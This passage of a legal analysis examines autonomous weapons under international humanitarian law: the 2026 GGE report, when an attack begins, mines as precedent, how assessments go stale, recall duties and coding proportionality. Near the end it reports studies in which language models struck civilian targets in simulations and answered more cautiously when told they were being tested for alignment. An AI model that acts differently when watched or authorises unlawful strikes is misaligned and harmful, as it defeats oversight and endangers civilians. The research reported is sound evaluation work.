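A few hours before the adoption, Turkey set out its conditions for joining the consensus. The United Nations transcript reproduces its statement in full. Turkey understood the agreed elements to create no new legal obligations and not to change existing ones. It read "must" in the report as referring to duties that a state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. Turkey also refused to acknowledge the formulations as settled customary law, and called the report a "technical reference".

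Russia stated its position at the preparatory meeting the following week. It called human control over these weapons an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanted states to decide for themselves on the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

Other states also limited what the text could prove, though less thoroughly. France reminded the group on 3 September that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Portugal said the group was neither codifying nor developing international law.

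A consensus text of this kind can still affect how lawyers read a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter takes account of any later agreement between a treaty's parties about its meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. If the parties to Additional Protocol I had agreed that Article 57 requires a human finding before activation, that would largely settle the question. The GGE report falls well short of this. The group works under another treaty, whose 128 parties include states that Additional Protocol I does not bind, such as the United States, Israel and Turkey, and leave out many that it does. The states in the group also disagreed openly about what the law behind "control and human judgment" requires, so their acceptance of that phrase does not show that they agree on what Article 57 means.

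The report is also weak evidence that states accept such a rule as customary law. Turkey expressly declined to do so. During the debate, Israel described judgement and control as possible means of supporting compliance and said they are not a separate rule.

But a government that says the report only restates existing law and creates no new duties will find it harder to argue that existing law gives people no role. Turkey guarded against this by tying every "must" to its own existing obligations. Many other states made no such reservation in the public debate, and some, such as Norway, said outright that humans must interpret the law and apply it to the facts.

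The report therefore counts modestly against Jensen's position that IHL requires no human judgement in selecting and engaging targets. He based that position partly on the disagreement among states in 2019, and seven years later the GGE adopted a text that connects control and human judgement with compliance. A defender of his position can answer, as Israel might, that judgement is necessary in practice because today's machines are not good enough, and the report does not exclude that answer. It also gives little support to the each-target view, since direct or indirect control leaves room for a judgement made before any target appears.

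### The two-year mandate

The GGE recommended that the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, endorse the GGE's set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which is a majority of the parties but not enough for a decision by consensus.

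Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts now have two years to do so and may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

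The mandate does not change the law on human assessment, but it gives states a chance to write a rule that they could not agree the existing treaties contain. They could require a person to determine before activation that an attack will be lawful, or to assess each target of a certain kind. The September disputes will probably return, because each rule would exclude a position that some government defended in the final week. A protocol would also bind only the states that consent to it. If the United States and Russia did not join, Russia would remain bound by Article 57 and the United States by customary law, and each would keep interpreting those rules for itself.

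## When an attack begins and how long an assessment stays valid

Requiring a person to assess an attack before it starts would settle little unless states also agreed on when an attack starts and how much of a mission counts as one attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, but does not specify when an attack begins or ends, or how to count attacks. This hardly matters with a rifle, because the decision, the shot and the hit come within seconds and concern one target. It matters more with an autonomous weapon, because hours may pass between the decision and the hit, and one decision may lead to many hits.

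An example with invented numbers shows why the answer matters. An officer wants to attack the radars of an enemy air-defence system with a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. The munition has one warhead and is equally likely to strike a radar at any of ten sites. Eight of the sites have no civilians nearby. At each of the other two, she expects a strike to kill six civilians. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a radar can justify, but suppose that a reasonable commander would accept up to three.

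A two-in-ten chance of killing six people gives an expected 1.2 deaths, well under the three that a reasonable commander would accept. She may therefore launch if the mission as a whole is the attack, but not if each possible strike has to be acceptable on its own, because the expected harm at two of the sites is double that limit. If the attack begins only when the munition selects a radar, the decisive assessment comes after she has launched.

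### Four ways to count one mission

Lawyers can treat either the single strike or the whole mission as the attack, and they can say it begins either when the weapon is activated or when it engages a target. These choices give four possible readings.

| Reading | When the assessment falls due | Who can make it | Result for the radar mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation | Before activation, for every possible strike | The person who activates the weapon | Fails because of two sites |
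| The mission is one attack that begins at activation | Before activation, for the mission as a whole | The person who activates the weapon | Passes, with 1.2 expected deaths |
| Each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon engages | Before each strike, once the weapon has found a target | A person with a working link to the weapon, or its software if the law allows that | Passes at eight sites and fails at two |
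| The mission is one attack that begins when the weapon first engages | Before the first strike, for that strike and any later ones | A person with a working link, or the software if the law allows that | Passes at eight sites and fails at two; with several warheads, the total would count |

The ICRC dates the attack from activation because people must have assessed it by then. This argument infers when the attack begins from a conclusion about who must assess it, so someone who thinks that software may do part of the assessing has no reason to accept it. The ICRC also counts every engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if several munitions hit it at once. Oddly, this means that if the munition circles for an hour and finds no radar, there was never an attack because it engaged nothing, although the officer had to assess ten possible attacks.

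The United States has suggested nearly the opposite. In a 2019 paper for the GGE, it said that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and that "the mere activation of a weapon system" might not be an attack at all. This would allow a commander to assess several strikes together and at a late stage.

In a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, SIPRI (the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) quotes that paper and discusses two ways to identify when an attack starts. The first is to look for the moment when the weapon directly endangers somebody. For a mine, that might be when a soldier buries it or when a lorry drives up to it. For the munition, it might be when it begins comparing signals with its stored profiles, since every radar in the area is then at risk, or only when it has selected one. The second is to look for the human act that sets off the violence,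 which would usually be activation. SIPRI allows for a possible exception where the user activates a weapon far from the area it will search and it starts searching only on arrival.

What counts as one attack matters as much as when it begins. For example, Wood's defence of the drone that clears a command centre works only if the whole raid is one attack.

Sari can place the assessment late without deciding when the attack begins, because he thinks that both verification and the weighing of harm have to wait until there is an actual target. On this account, the officer's calculation at launch is only a forecast.

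She must make a first assessment before activating the munition, whenever the attack is held to begin. Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack, which they do before it begins on every reading, and its duty of constant care covers military operations in general. A late start mainly affects what she must still do after activation. If an assessment is still due when the munition finds a radar, a person or a program must be able to make it then, and without a radio link only a program can. A late start can therefore suit both people who want a human to look at every target and people who would let a machine do it.

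### The attack "as a whole"

Ten states declared when they joined Additional Protocol I that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack considered as a whole, "not from isolated or particular parts". Eight are NATO members: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The others are Australia and New Zealand. The United States takes the same position in its Law of War Manual.

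The declarations address the problem of attacks whose value appears later and somewhere else. In the Second World War, the Allies staged feigned attacks so that they could land in Normandy. Such a raid gains little where the bombs fall, so a rule that counted only the damage there would treat it as almost worthless.

But "as a whole" could also be read to cover a campaign or a war. In the International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a study group whose members included Corn, Gisel, Sari and Schmitt said that the attack as a whole must be a finite operation with defined limits, and certainly not the entire conflict. The group found that the declaring states had given no official explanation of the phrase, and that some commentators took it to refer to the overall campaign plan. It objected that this reading hardly fits the treaty's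 words "concrete and direct" and would confuse the rule on attacks with the separate rule that a state's use of force in self-defence must be proportionate. The group saw signs of this confusion in a 1992 Pentagon report on the Gulf War, which allowed for weighing harm either target by target or against the objectives of the campaign.

The study group also rejected a 2005 award by the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. The commission had assessed the advantage of bombing a power plant in relation to the conflict as a whole, and had counted effective pressure to end the war as a military advantage. The study group considered such pressure a political gain.

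These limits rule out the broadest version of the reading that a mission is one attack. A two-hour search of ten known sites is finite, but a headquarters that keeps munitions in the air for weeks, replacing each one when its fuel runs low, is running something much closer to a campaign.

Even within a finite attack, the declarations concern the advantage and do not allow the officer to average the harm. Suppose she sends ten munitions, one to each site, to blind the air-defence system before her aircraft cross the border. She expects twelve deaths, all at the two inhabited sites. Destroying one radar could justify three deaths, but destroying all ten may be worth more than ten times as much, because the enemy could no longer cover the gaps. If destroying all ten could justify 70 deaths, each strike contributes an advantage that could justify seven, and the strikes at the inhabited sites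 pass.

The ICRC accepts this kind of reasoning when the strikes belong together, as they do here. The result changes because each radar has greater value. Having eight empty sites does not make a strike at the other two less deadly. If the radars had no military connection, each strike would still have to meet a limit of three, and two would fail.

The officer must also avoid counting the same advantage ten times. If she allowed 70 deaths for each strike, she could accept 700 deaths for an advantage that can justify only 70. Anyone who relies on the advantage of the whole attack must therefore count all of its harm.

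SIPRI asks whether the ban on treating separate military objectives in a town as a single target stops an army from programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission without further guidance. It probably does not, so long as the weapon strikes each target separately and each strike is lawful. But the ban is a good reason to distrust a calculation that counts ten radars scattered through a city as one objective just because one munition might hit any of them.

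Assessments of larger operations are still useful. In his thesis, *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, van den Boogaard (2019) argues that armed forces must assess proportionality for the whole campaign as well as for each incident. He notes that the committee on the 1999 NATO bombing drew a general conclusion from the campaign's total deaths without explaining what standard it used. The committee declined to review the campaign "bomb by bomb", though it also looked into incidents that appeared to have killed three or more civilians.

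Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British defence ministry used operations from 1998 and 1999 to suggest that an air campaign might kill around 150 civilians and injure 500. It added that the targets were not yet defined well enough for a proper estimate of the whole campaign, and that more detailed figures would have to be produced case by case. Van den Boogaard adds that an estimate of harm is worthless until somebody compares it with the military gain. A figure based on past campaigns can help a government decide how to fight, but a pilot cannot use it to work out which building has a family inside. The officer's average of 1.2 has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

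### Mines as a precedent

States have long regulated naval mines, which explode when something comes near them, without anyone choosing the victim. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is the only treaty that directly regulates naval mine warfare, according to *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014). The convention's prohibitions apply to laying the mines. A navy may not lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, or anchored mines unless they become harmless as soon as they break loose. Letts also lists wider principles that lawyers have drawn from the convention and from customary law. These require mines to serve a legitimate military purpose, and they require the navy to announce minefields, record where they are, and either keep some control over the mines or be able to make them safe.

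Amended Protocol II of 1996, which covers landmines and booby traps, is closer to the modern rules on attack. It repeats much of Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, including the test of excessive harm, but refers to "indiscriminate use" instead of indiscriminate attacks. It defines such use as "any placement" of a mine that fails the treaty's conditions. A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine must therefore weigh the expected harm when laying it, without knowing which vehicle will set it off. The soldier must also look ahead, because the circumstances that determine which precautions are feasible include the effect on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, the use of fences, signs, warnings and monitoring, and the available alternatives.

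SIPRI considers activating an autonomous weapon probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine, and the ICRC also cites Amended Protocol II in support of its reading. The protocol is the best precedent for the view that a person must assess the attack at launch, because it shows that the law can require an assessment of harm to people whom nobody can yet identify. It poses a problem for Sari's view, since an attacker who lays a mine never verifies the particular vehicle that sets it off, though he could reply that mines have a special treaty. It also poses a problem for the United States, which has joined the protocol and so accepts a proportionality test for laying a mine, but doubts that activating an autonomous weapon is an attack.

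One weakness of the precedent, however, is that the 1996 drafters avoided the word "attack". SIPRI suggests this may be because they considered the use of a mine equivalent to an attack, but a critic could conclude instead that they needed a separate rule because laying a mine is not an attack.

The naval rules help even less with the meaning of that word. Strictly, the 1907 convention covers only automatic contact mines. Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, the Protocol's rules for protecting civilians apply to war at sea only where it may affect civilians on land. Michael Bothe, the German lawyer who criticised the reasonable military commander standard, has written that the Protocol does not regulate naval mines. Elmar Rauch feared that it did, and that naval staffs might hardly be able to plan mine warfare as a result. Letts largely avoids the dispute by relying on customary law,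 which also protects civilians at sea.

Mines also differ from a searching weapon because they are supposed to stay where they are laid, so a navy can mark a minefield on a chart and an army can fence one off. These measures matter because the original assessment becomes less reliable over time. A military road that a soldier mines may be on the way to a school a year later.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

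The officer removes the two inhabited radar sites from the search area. This fixes the problem she knew about, but it also removes a fifth of the places where the munition might find a target. The remaining eight sites were all empty when a drone last passed over them.

Now suppose that at each site there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that a group of six civilians will arrive and stay. The chance that they have arrived after *n* minutes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The figures below assume that arrivals at different sites are independent.

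| Time since the last look | Chance of civilians at a given site | Expected deaths from a strike there | Chance of civilians at one or more of the eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.6% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 hour | 45% | 2.7 | 99% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 4.2 | Over 99.9% |

Expected deaths at each site exceed three after about 69 minutes. If the officer goes by expected deaths alone, she can run the mission for a little over an hour. But if she has to be sure that no foreseeable strike would kill six people, she will struggle to meet that requirement after ten minutes, because civilians have probably reached one of the sites by then.

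The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful points towards the stricter answer, although the ICRC requires her to consider only the changes she can reasonably foresee. The law does not fix how unlikely an arrival must be before she may disregard it. In practice she would also have to estimate the 1 per cent from what the drone had seen on other days, and that estimate might be far too low on a market morning.

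An average is a fairer measure here than it was for the original ten sites, because the officer knew which two of those had people beside them and could exclude them, while nobody can know in advance which of the eight will receive visitors. But allowing an average when the harm can't be located creates a temptation not to look. If she had known only that two of the ten sites were inhabited, but not which two, every site would have carried an expected 1.2 deaths and all ten would have passed, so her ignorance would have made the mission look lawful. The duty to do everything feasible to verify the target and assess the harm prevents this if she could have sent a drone to look.

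Limits on area and on time address different risks. A ten-minute limit would not have protected civilians at the two inhabited sites, who were in danger from the first minute. Excluding those sites would protect them, but not civilians who arrive at the other sites later. Searching a smaller area does reduce the number of places where civilians might arrive. If the officer searches two empty sites instead of eight, the chance that civilians reach at least one of them within ten minutes falls from 55 to 18 per cent.

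Travel time counts as well. If the munition needs 40 minutes to reach the area, the chance of civilians at any given site is already 33 per cent when the munition starts searching. A lawyer may say that the attack begins only then, but the commander's forecast still has to cover the whole time from the drone's last look at the sites to the strike.

SIPRI found in 2021 that states had yet to set out detailed positions on how far ahead an attacker may make these assessments. The dominant view seemed to be that this depends on the surroundings. An early assessment may remain valid in a static place without civilians, but in a busy, changeable place it has to come closer to the use of force. The chair of the GGE's 2020 meetings likewise noted that human judgement had to be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack" to remain valid. This approach makes sense because an assessment can become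 less reliable after ten minutes at a busy crossroads than after a day in an empty desert.

Others argue that the duty of constant care requires assessment throughout the operation. The ICRC wants attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It says that instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. In the example, checking every site every ten minutes would keep the chance of undetected civilians at any one of them below 10 per cent, however long the munition stayed in the air.

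### Whether the law requires a way to call off the attack

A new assessment helps only if someone can act on it. States disagree about whether the Article 57 duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack requires them to use weapons they can call back.

Some infer that the duty to suspend an attack implies supervision and a power of veto, because an army that cannot stop a weapon cannot suspend the attack. SIPRI cites papers by Venezuela and by a group of nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, for this interpretation. It also notes an argument that precautions may restrict autonomous weapons more than either distinction or proportionality does.

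Other states reply that this could make "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, unlawful. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting moves at machine speed, and think that in some air-defence situations the machine is better placed than a person to take the precautions.

The treaty limits the duties to verify targets and choose less harmful means to what is feasible, but its sentence on cancelling or suspending an attack does not contain that word. The ICRC's study of customary law adds it, requiring a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend. The treaty therefore supports a strict duty more clearly than the customary rule does, but the customary rule is the one that binds the United States and Israel.

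Yet the treaty itself limits the duty to cases where the problem "becomes apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to a crew that cannot observe the target. Read literally, this would let an army escape the duty by not watching. That is a strong objection to any reading that requires an attacker to react only to what it happens to notice.

The best answer to that objection is the duty to choose less harmful means, which in the ICRC's view may require an army to prefer a weapon that lets a person intervene. The International Law Association group pointed out that what is feasible depends on the means a commander has. Live pictures from a drone, for example, make it feasible to keep gathering information during an attack, which a commander could not do without them. But a shortage of equipment does not generally excuse a commander, who must explore other options and must not attack if the available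 means cannot establish that the target is military.

On this reading, existing law requires attackers to use a means of recall if they have one, and to consider the lack of one when they choose a weapon and decide how long to run it. It does not ban a weapon merely because nobody can recall it. If the officer has two munitions that differ only in their radio link, she should take the one she can recall. If she has only the one she can't recall, running it for ten minutes over eight empty sites may be defensible, but running it for two hours would not be.

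When the attack begins matters more here than it did for her first assessment. If it begins at activation, the duty to suspend it lasts throughout the search. If it begins when the munition dives at a radar, the duty applies for only a few seconds and can have little effect. People who favour a late start can reply that the duty of constant care still applies during the search, but that duty is much vaguer than a duty to suspend the attack. The ICRC's reading therefore protects civilians better here, although the argument for it is circular.

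A pause can make it unclear whether an attack has continued or a new one has begun. Suppose the officer suspends the search because several cars have stopped beside a radar, and resumes it after twenty minutes. SIPRI suggests that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one may not. If she used the pause to change the target profile from radars to rocket launchers, it would be hard to deny that she had begun a new attack. If she changed nothing, it should make little difference whether the resumed search counts as a new attack. She stopped because her earlier assessment no longer held, so she has to find out whether the cars have left and whether anyone else has arrived.

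The link to the munition may fail, and the enemy has good reason to jam it. An officer who relies on being able to suspend the attack must therefore know before launch what the munition will do if the link is lost. The 1907 convention addressed this problem for drifting mines by requiring them to become harmless within one hour after control over them was lost.

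## Whether the weighing can be written into a system in advance

Once an enemy has jammed the link to a munition, only instructions already in its software can stop a strike that would kill too many civilians. An army can avoid the problem by keeping such weapons away from civilians, as the ICRC proposes. Otherwise, someone has to write the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage into the weapon before the mission. Armed forces have a standard method for forecasting the harm but none for valuing the advantage.

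### Estimating the harm

Military staff use collateral damage estimation to predict what a strike will do to civilians and their property near a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out the US policy, and Defense Daily reports that a later edition is classified. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the analysts' tools, including casualty worksheets, software and tables of effects radii. An effects radius is roughly the distance from the aim point within which a given weapon can do serious harm.

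Staff first look at what surrounds the target, including anything on the no-strike list. They draw a circle with the weapon's effects radius and see which civilian buildings fall inside it. If any do, they look for a different weapon, angle or hour that would spare those buildings. If some harm remains likely, they estimate casualties. Schmitt and Thurnher list the factors as the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the probability that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of.

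Invented numbers can illustrate the estimate for the rocket launcher parked beside a block of flats. Forty people sleep in the building. The circle for a large bomb covers a quarter of it, and the bomb would kill about half the people in that part, so the estimate is 40 × 0.25 × 0.5, or five deaths. At midday, with 16 people at home, the estimate falls to two. At night, a smaller bomb whose circle covers only a twentieth of the building would kill about one person.

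These figures depend on how many people are normally at home, so they do not show whether the families left last week or their neighbours have moved in with them. The method may also be biased. Defense Daily reports an argument for recalibrating it wherever it systematically overstates or understates civilian casualties, while the Pentagon maintains that the process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data from strikes. But these are problems of measurement, and Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could do this kind of calculation.

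### From an estimate to a rank

The commander still has to judge whether five deaths would be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the estimate as a policy tool for deciding which level of command must approve a strike.

For years, US forces used a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value to determine who had to approve a strike. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains that a strike expected to cause more civilian casualties than the cut-off needed approval from senior military leaders or, in sensitive cases, from as high as the president. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), relying on a study of leaked documents and testimony, states that the cut-off was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. In the later air war against ISIS, a strike at Hatra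 in Iraq violated a cut-off of zero. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links a subsequent increase in tolerance for civilian casualties to a new strategy of retaking Ramadi and pressuring Raqqa.

The law on excessive harm stayed the same each time the cut-off number changed. A strike expected to kill 29 people to hit a broken launcher would have been illegal in Iraq in 2003 even though it fell below the cut-off, and a strike above the cut-off could be lawful if the target was important enough. According to Defense Daily, the US removed the numbers from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch regretted this, because a cut-off makes a military discuss acceptable civilian casualties before it enters a theatre.

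A cut-off of this kind is easy to program, but it works differently in a weapon that has lost its communications link. When an estimate exceeds the cut-off, a staff officer can call a general for a decision. The disconnected weapon has no one to consult, so the cut-off determines whether the attack goes ahead instead of triggering a referral.

### A preset limit for each type of target

Schmitt and Thurnher would preset a separate limit on civilian harm for each type of target. In the earlier notation, the weapon estimates *h* during the mission and compares it with the limit *T*, which stands for *k* × *a*. They think a limit of one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. They do not expect the limit to be exact, because the law judges commanders by reasonableness too.

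They acknowledge that military advantage depends on context, which makes it difficult to set a limit in advance. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so five civilian deaths that would be acceptable in the first week may be excessive in the last. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is also worth more than destroying one far behind the front. They therefore want the limit to be either very conservative or adjustable. They expect that algorithms could later raise it when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks, or change it according to whether a tank is heading towards the front.

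An adjustable limit works well as long as someone who knows the state of the campaign can communicate with the weapon. The automatic adjustments are less convincing because they rely on proxies. A tank driving away from the front may be going for repairs or going round a hill to attack from the other side.

Even a conservative limit on civilian deaths can permit a disproportionate attack when the target has little military value. If the weapon finds a tank that its crew abandoned yesterday, destroying it brings almost no advantage, but a limit of one still allows the weapon to kill a passer-by. Only a limit of zero is safe whatever state the tank is in, and that comes close to what the ICRC proposes. Schmitt and Thurnher could reply that a commander may reasonably send the weapon if abandoned tanks are rare in that sector. That is a fair answer, but it relies on the commander's knowledge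 of the sector, which is not in the software.

A limit on civilian deaths per tank also does not limit the total for the mission. If the limit is one, attacking thirty tanks could kill thirty civilians, and the thirtieth tank may belong to a unit that has already stopped fighting.

### A model of the whole targeting cycle

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, go further and translate the commander's entire targeting cycle into a design for software. It is a framework rather than a working weapon, and it performs the following steps:

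1. It takes in intelligence and the general state of operations, and lists the available decisions. Each decision combines a target with a weapon, ammunition and a method of delivery.
2. It removes decisions that aim at people or objects the law protects.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and their probabilities.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians, and uses the probabilities to calculate expected scores.
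5. It tests each decision for proportionality, for the least harm, for the least dangerous target among those with a similar advantage, for compliance with weapons treaties, and for whether it meets the commander's goals.
6. It ranks the decisions that pass every test by military advantage. If none passes, it reports that no lawful attack will meet the goals.

The design keeps the tests in explicit rules, so that an investigator can see why the system allowed an attack. The system may use machine learning, which is less transparent, to recognise objects and predict results. A commander can also delegate only some of the tests, for example by letting a drone minimise harm while a person judges proportionality.

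*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, states the proportionality test as a ratio. An attack is legal if the incidental harm divided by the military advantage is no more than *p*. This is the same as requiring *h* ≤ *k* × *a*, with *p* in place of *k*. The table applies this test to the launcher at night, with *p* set at 0.3 and a commander who wants an advantage of at least 5. All the figures are invented.

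| Option | Expected deaths | Advantage | Deaths per unit of advantage | Proportionate? | Meets the goal? | Lowest ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Small bomb now | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack later on an empty road | 0 | 3 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The small bomb looks like the right choice if waiting would give up too much of the advantage. But it fails the rules as written, which require a decision to have the best ratio of all the options, including those that miss the commander's goal. The software would report that no acceptable attack exists. This mistake at least protects civilians, and a programmer could correct it by having the software compare only the options that meet the goal.

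The 2023 paper contains a more dangerous error. It replaces harm with a score for civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises, and then allows an attack if the military advantage is no greater than *p* times that score. As printed, this test allows any attack with no military advantage, however many people it would kill, and makes a more valuable attack harder to approve. The separate test for the commander's goals would probably stop a worthless attack, and the 2022 formula does not have this fault. Still, the error shows how easily someone can get a familiar legal rule wrong when writing it as code.

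Even with the formulas corrected, the answer depends on numbers that people supply. If the launcher's value doubles because it is about to fire on a supply column, the ratio for the large bomb falls to 0.25 and the bomb passes. Someone has to choose *p* and the goals, and to score advantage and harm, either by writing a formula or by labelling many example results from which a program learns. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a companion paper, reports an experimental verification of the system, but Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is the scoring, not the tests.

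Zurek and colleagues describe two options: a commander can supply the values for each attack, or the system can produce them automatically from earlier formulas and labels. In the second case, people still influence the decision indirectly, and Zurek and colleagues leave open whether that amounts to human control. That influence gives people very little control over any particular strike, because a person who once gave "rocket launcher destroyed" a score of 8 did not know about this launcher, the supply column or the flats.

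### Whether there is a right value to program

The officers and academics in Statman and colleagues' experiment gave such different answers that there may be no correct value. This matters less to a programmer because the proportionality rule sets an upper limit, which an army need not reach. The programmer therefore needs a value that is safely low, not one that every expert would choose. About three-quarters of the officers who named a number would have accepted at least 30 deaths in an attack on the enemy headquarters, so only about a quarter of them could call a limit of 30 too permissive.

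A fixed value would also be more consistent. How two families in similar danger were treated would no longer depend on which officer was on duty, and a commander's fatigue or recent loss of soldiers would not raise the number. A government could debate the number before a war, as Holewinski wanted.

However, consistency is an advantage only if the value is a good one. An unusually permissive officer affects only the strikes he or she approves, while a permissive value in software affects every strike by every copy of the weapon. Even a good value for *k* does not determine *a*, because an army can decide in advance how many deaths a unit of advantage may justify, but not how much advantage attacking a particular bridge will offer on a given day.

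Valuing the harm is also difficult. Zurek and colleagues note that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is much less clear how to compare a museum full of art with a hotel full of guests. They suggest that a program might infer such weights from many past cases. But if the commanders in those cases disagreed, the program would learn some average of their views, which may be a value none of them held.

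Some of the precautions are easier to program because they don't require weighing lives against military advantage. If two bombs would destroy a launcher equally well, the software only has to select the one expected to kill fewer civilians. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* considers precautions more protective in practice than proportionality, which it calls highly subjective. The case for writing legal judgement into a weapon is therefore strongest for minimising harm between equally effective options, with a strict limit on the harm allowed, and weakest for deciding what a target is worth.

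### Tests of language models

A large language model can read a campaign plan and respond to the context, which might seem to remove the need for a formula. Drinkall tested how such models choose targets in a simulated air conflict. Six imaginary nations, all played by the same model, each chose three actions per turn for 14 turns. Their menu of 30 actions included five strikes on military targets, five on objects with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games, ten in each of three regions.

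Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, or about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions a game allowed. The models' strikes on civilian or mixed-use targets also became more destructive, with average expected casualties per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

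Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures came from a few historical incidents for each type of target and did not account for the time of day or how many people lived nearby. A model that bombs a hospital has broken the rule of distinction, so most of the alarming results do not concern proportionality.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Its compliance score is the share of legal constraints on which a model gave a lawful recommendation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. Small models matter because a weapon that has lost its communications link can run only the software it carries. When the researchers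 compressed the weakest of the three to save memory, its score fell to 7.5 per cent. Without compression, the small models took about half a minute per decision, but the researchers wanted an answer within five seconds.

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, more than any other kind. The large models sometimes made errors about proportionality when several military aims competed, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals without identifying them as legally protected. To score proportionality, three military law experts turned the rule into a checklist based on precedents, and three language models, all of which were also being tested, applied it. The compliance scores therefore measure agreement with these experts' checklist, and other experts might have written a stricter or looser one.

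*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by testing knowledge of the rules. It put 519 multiple-choice questions on US military rules to 21 models, and the best answered 95.4 per cent correctly. In one question, a strike will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive.

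The wording of a test can also change the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models without that sentence, and civilian victims were the most important factor for 12 with it. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will weigh civilian deaths in the field as it does in an obvious test.

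A reviewer could also check whether a model applies the same standard to both sides. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a bombing that kills 106 civilians to hit one suspected militant, with Saudi Arabia attacking Yemen in one version and Yemen attacking Saudi Arabia in the other. In the published pair of answers, the model called the attack a severe violation both times, but it questioned the scenario's premise only when Yemen was the attacker. The case was easy because the scenario stated that there were less harmful ways to reach the target.

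### What a legal review can decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I imposes the one duty that expressly applies at the design stage. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can rule out a weapon that a treaty bans or that nobody could use lawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an autonomous weapon that spreads a biological agent, whose effects no one could control.

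Most weapons are lawful in some places and unlawful in others, so reviewers must assess them for their intended use. Kwik and colleagues point to the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities in the Gulf War. Such a missile might pass a review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians. A weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects may also be acceptable if it operates only under water.

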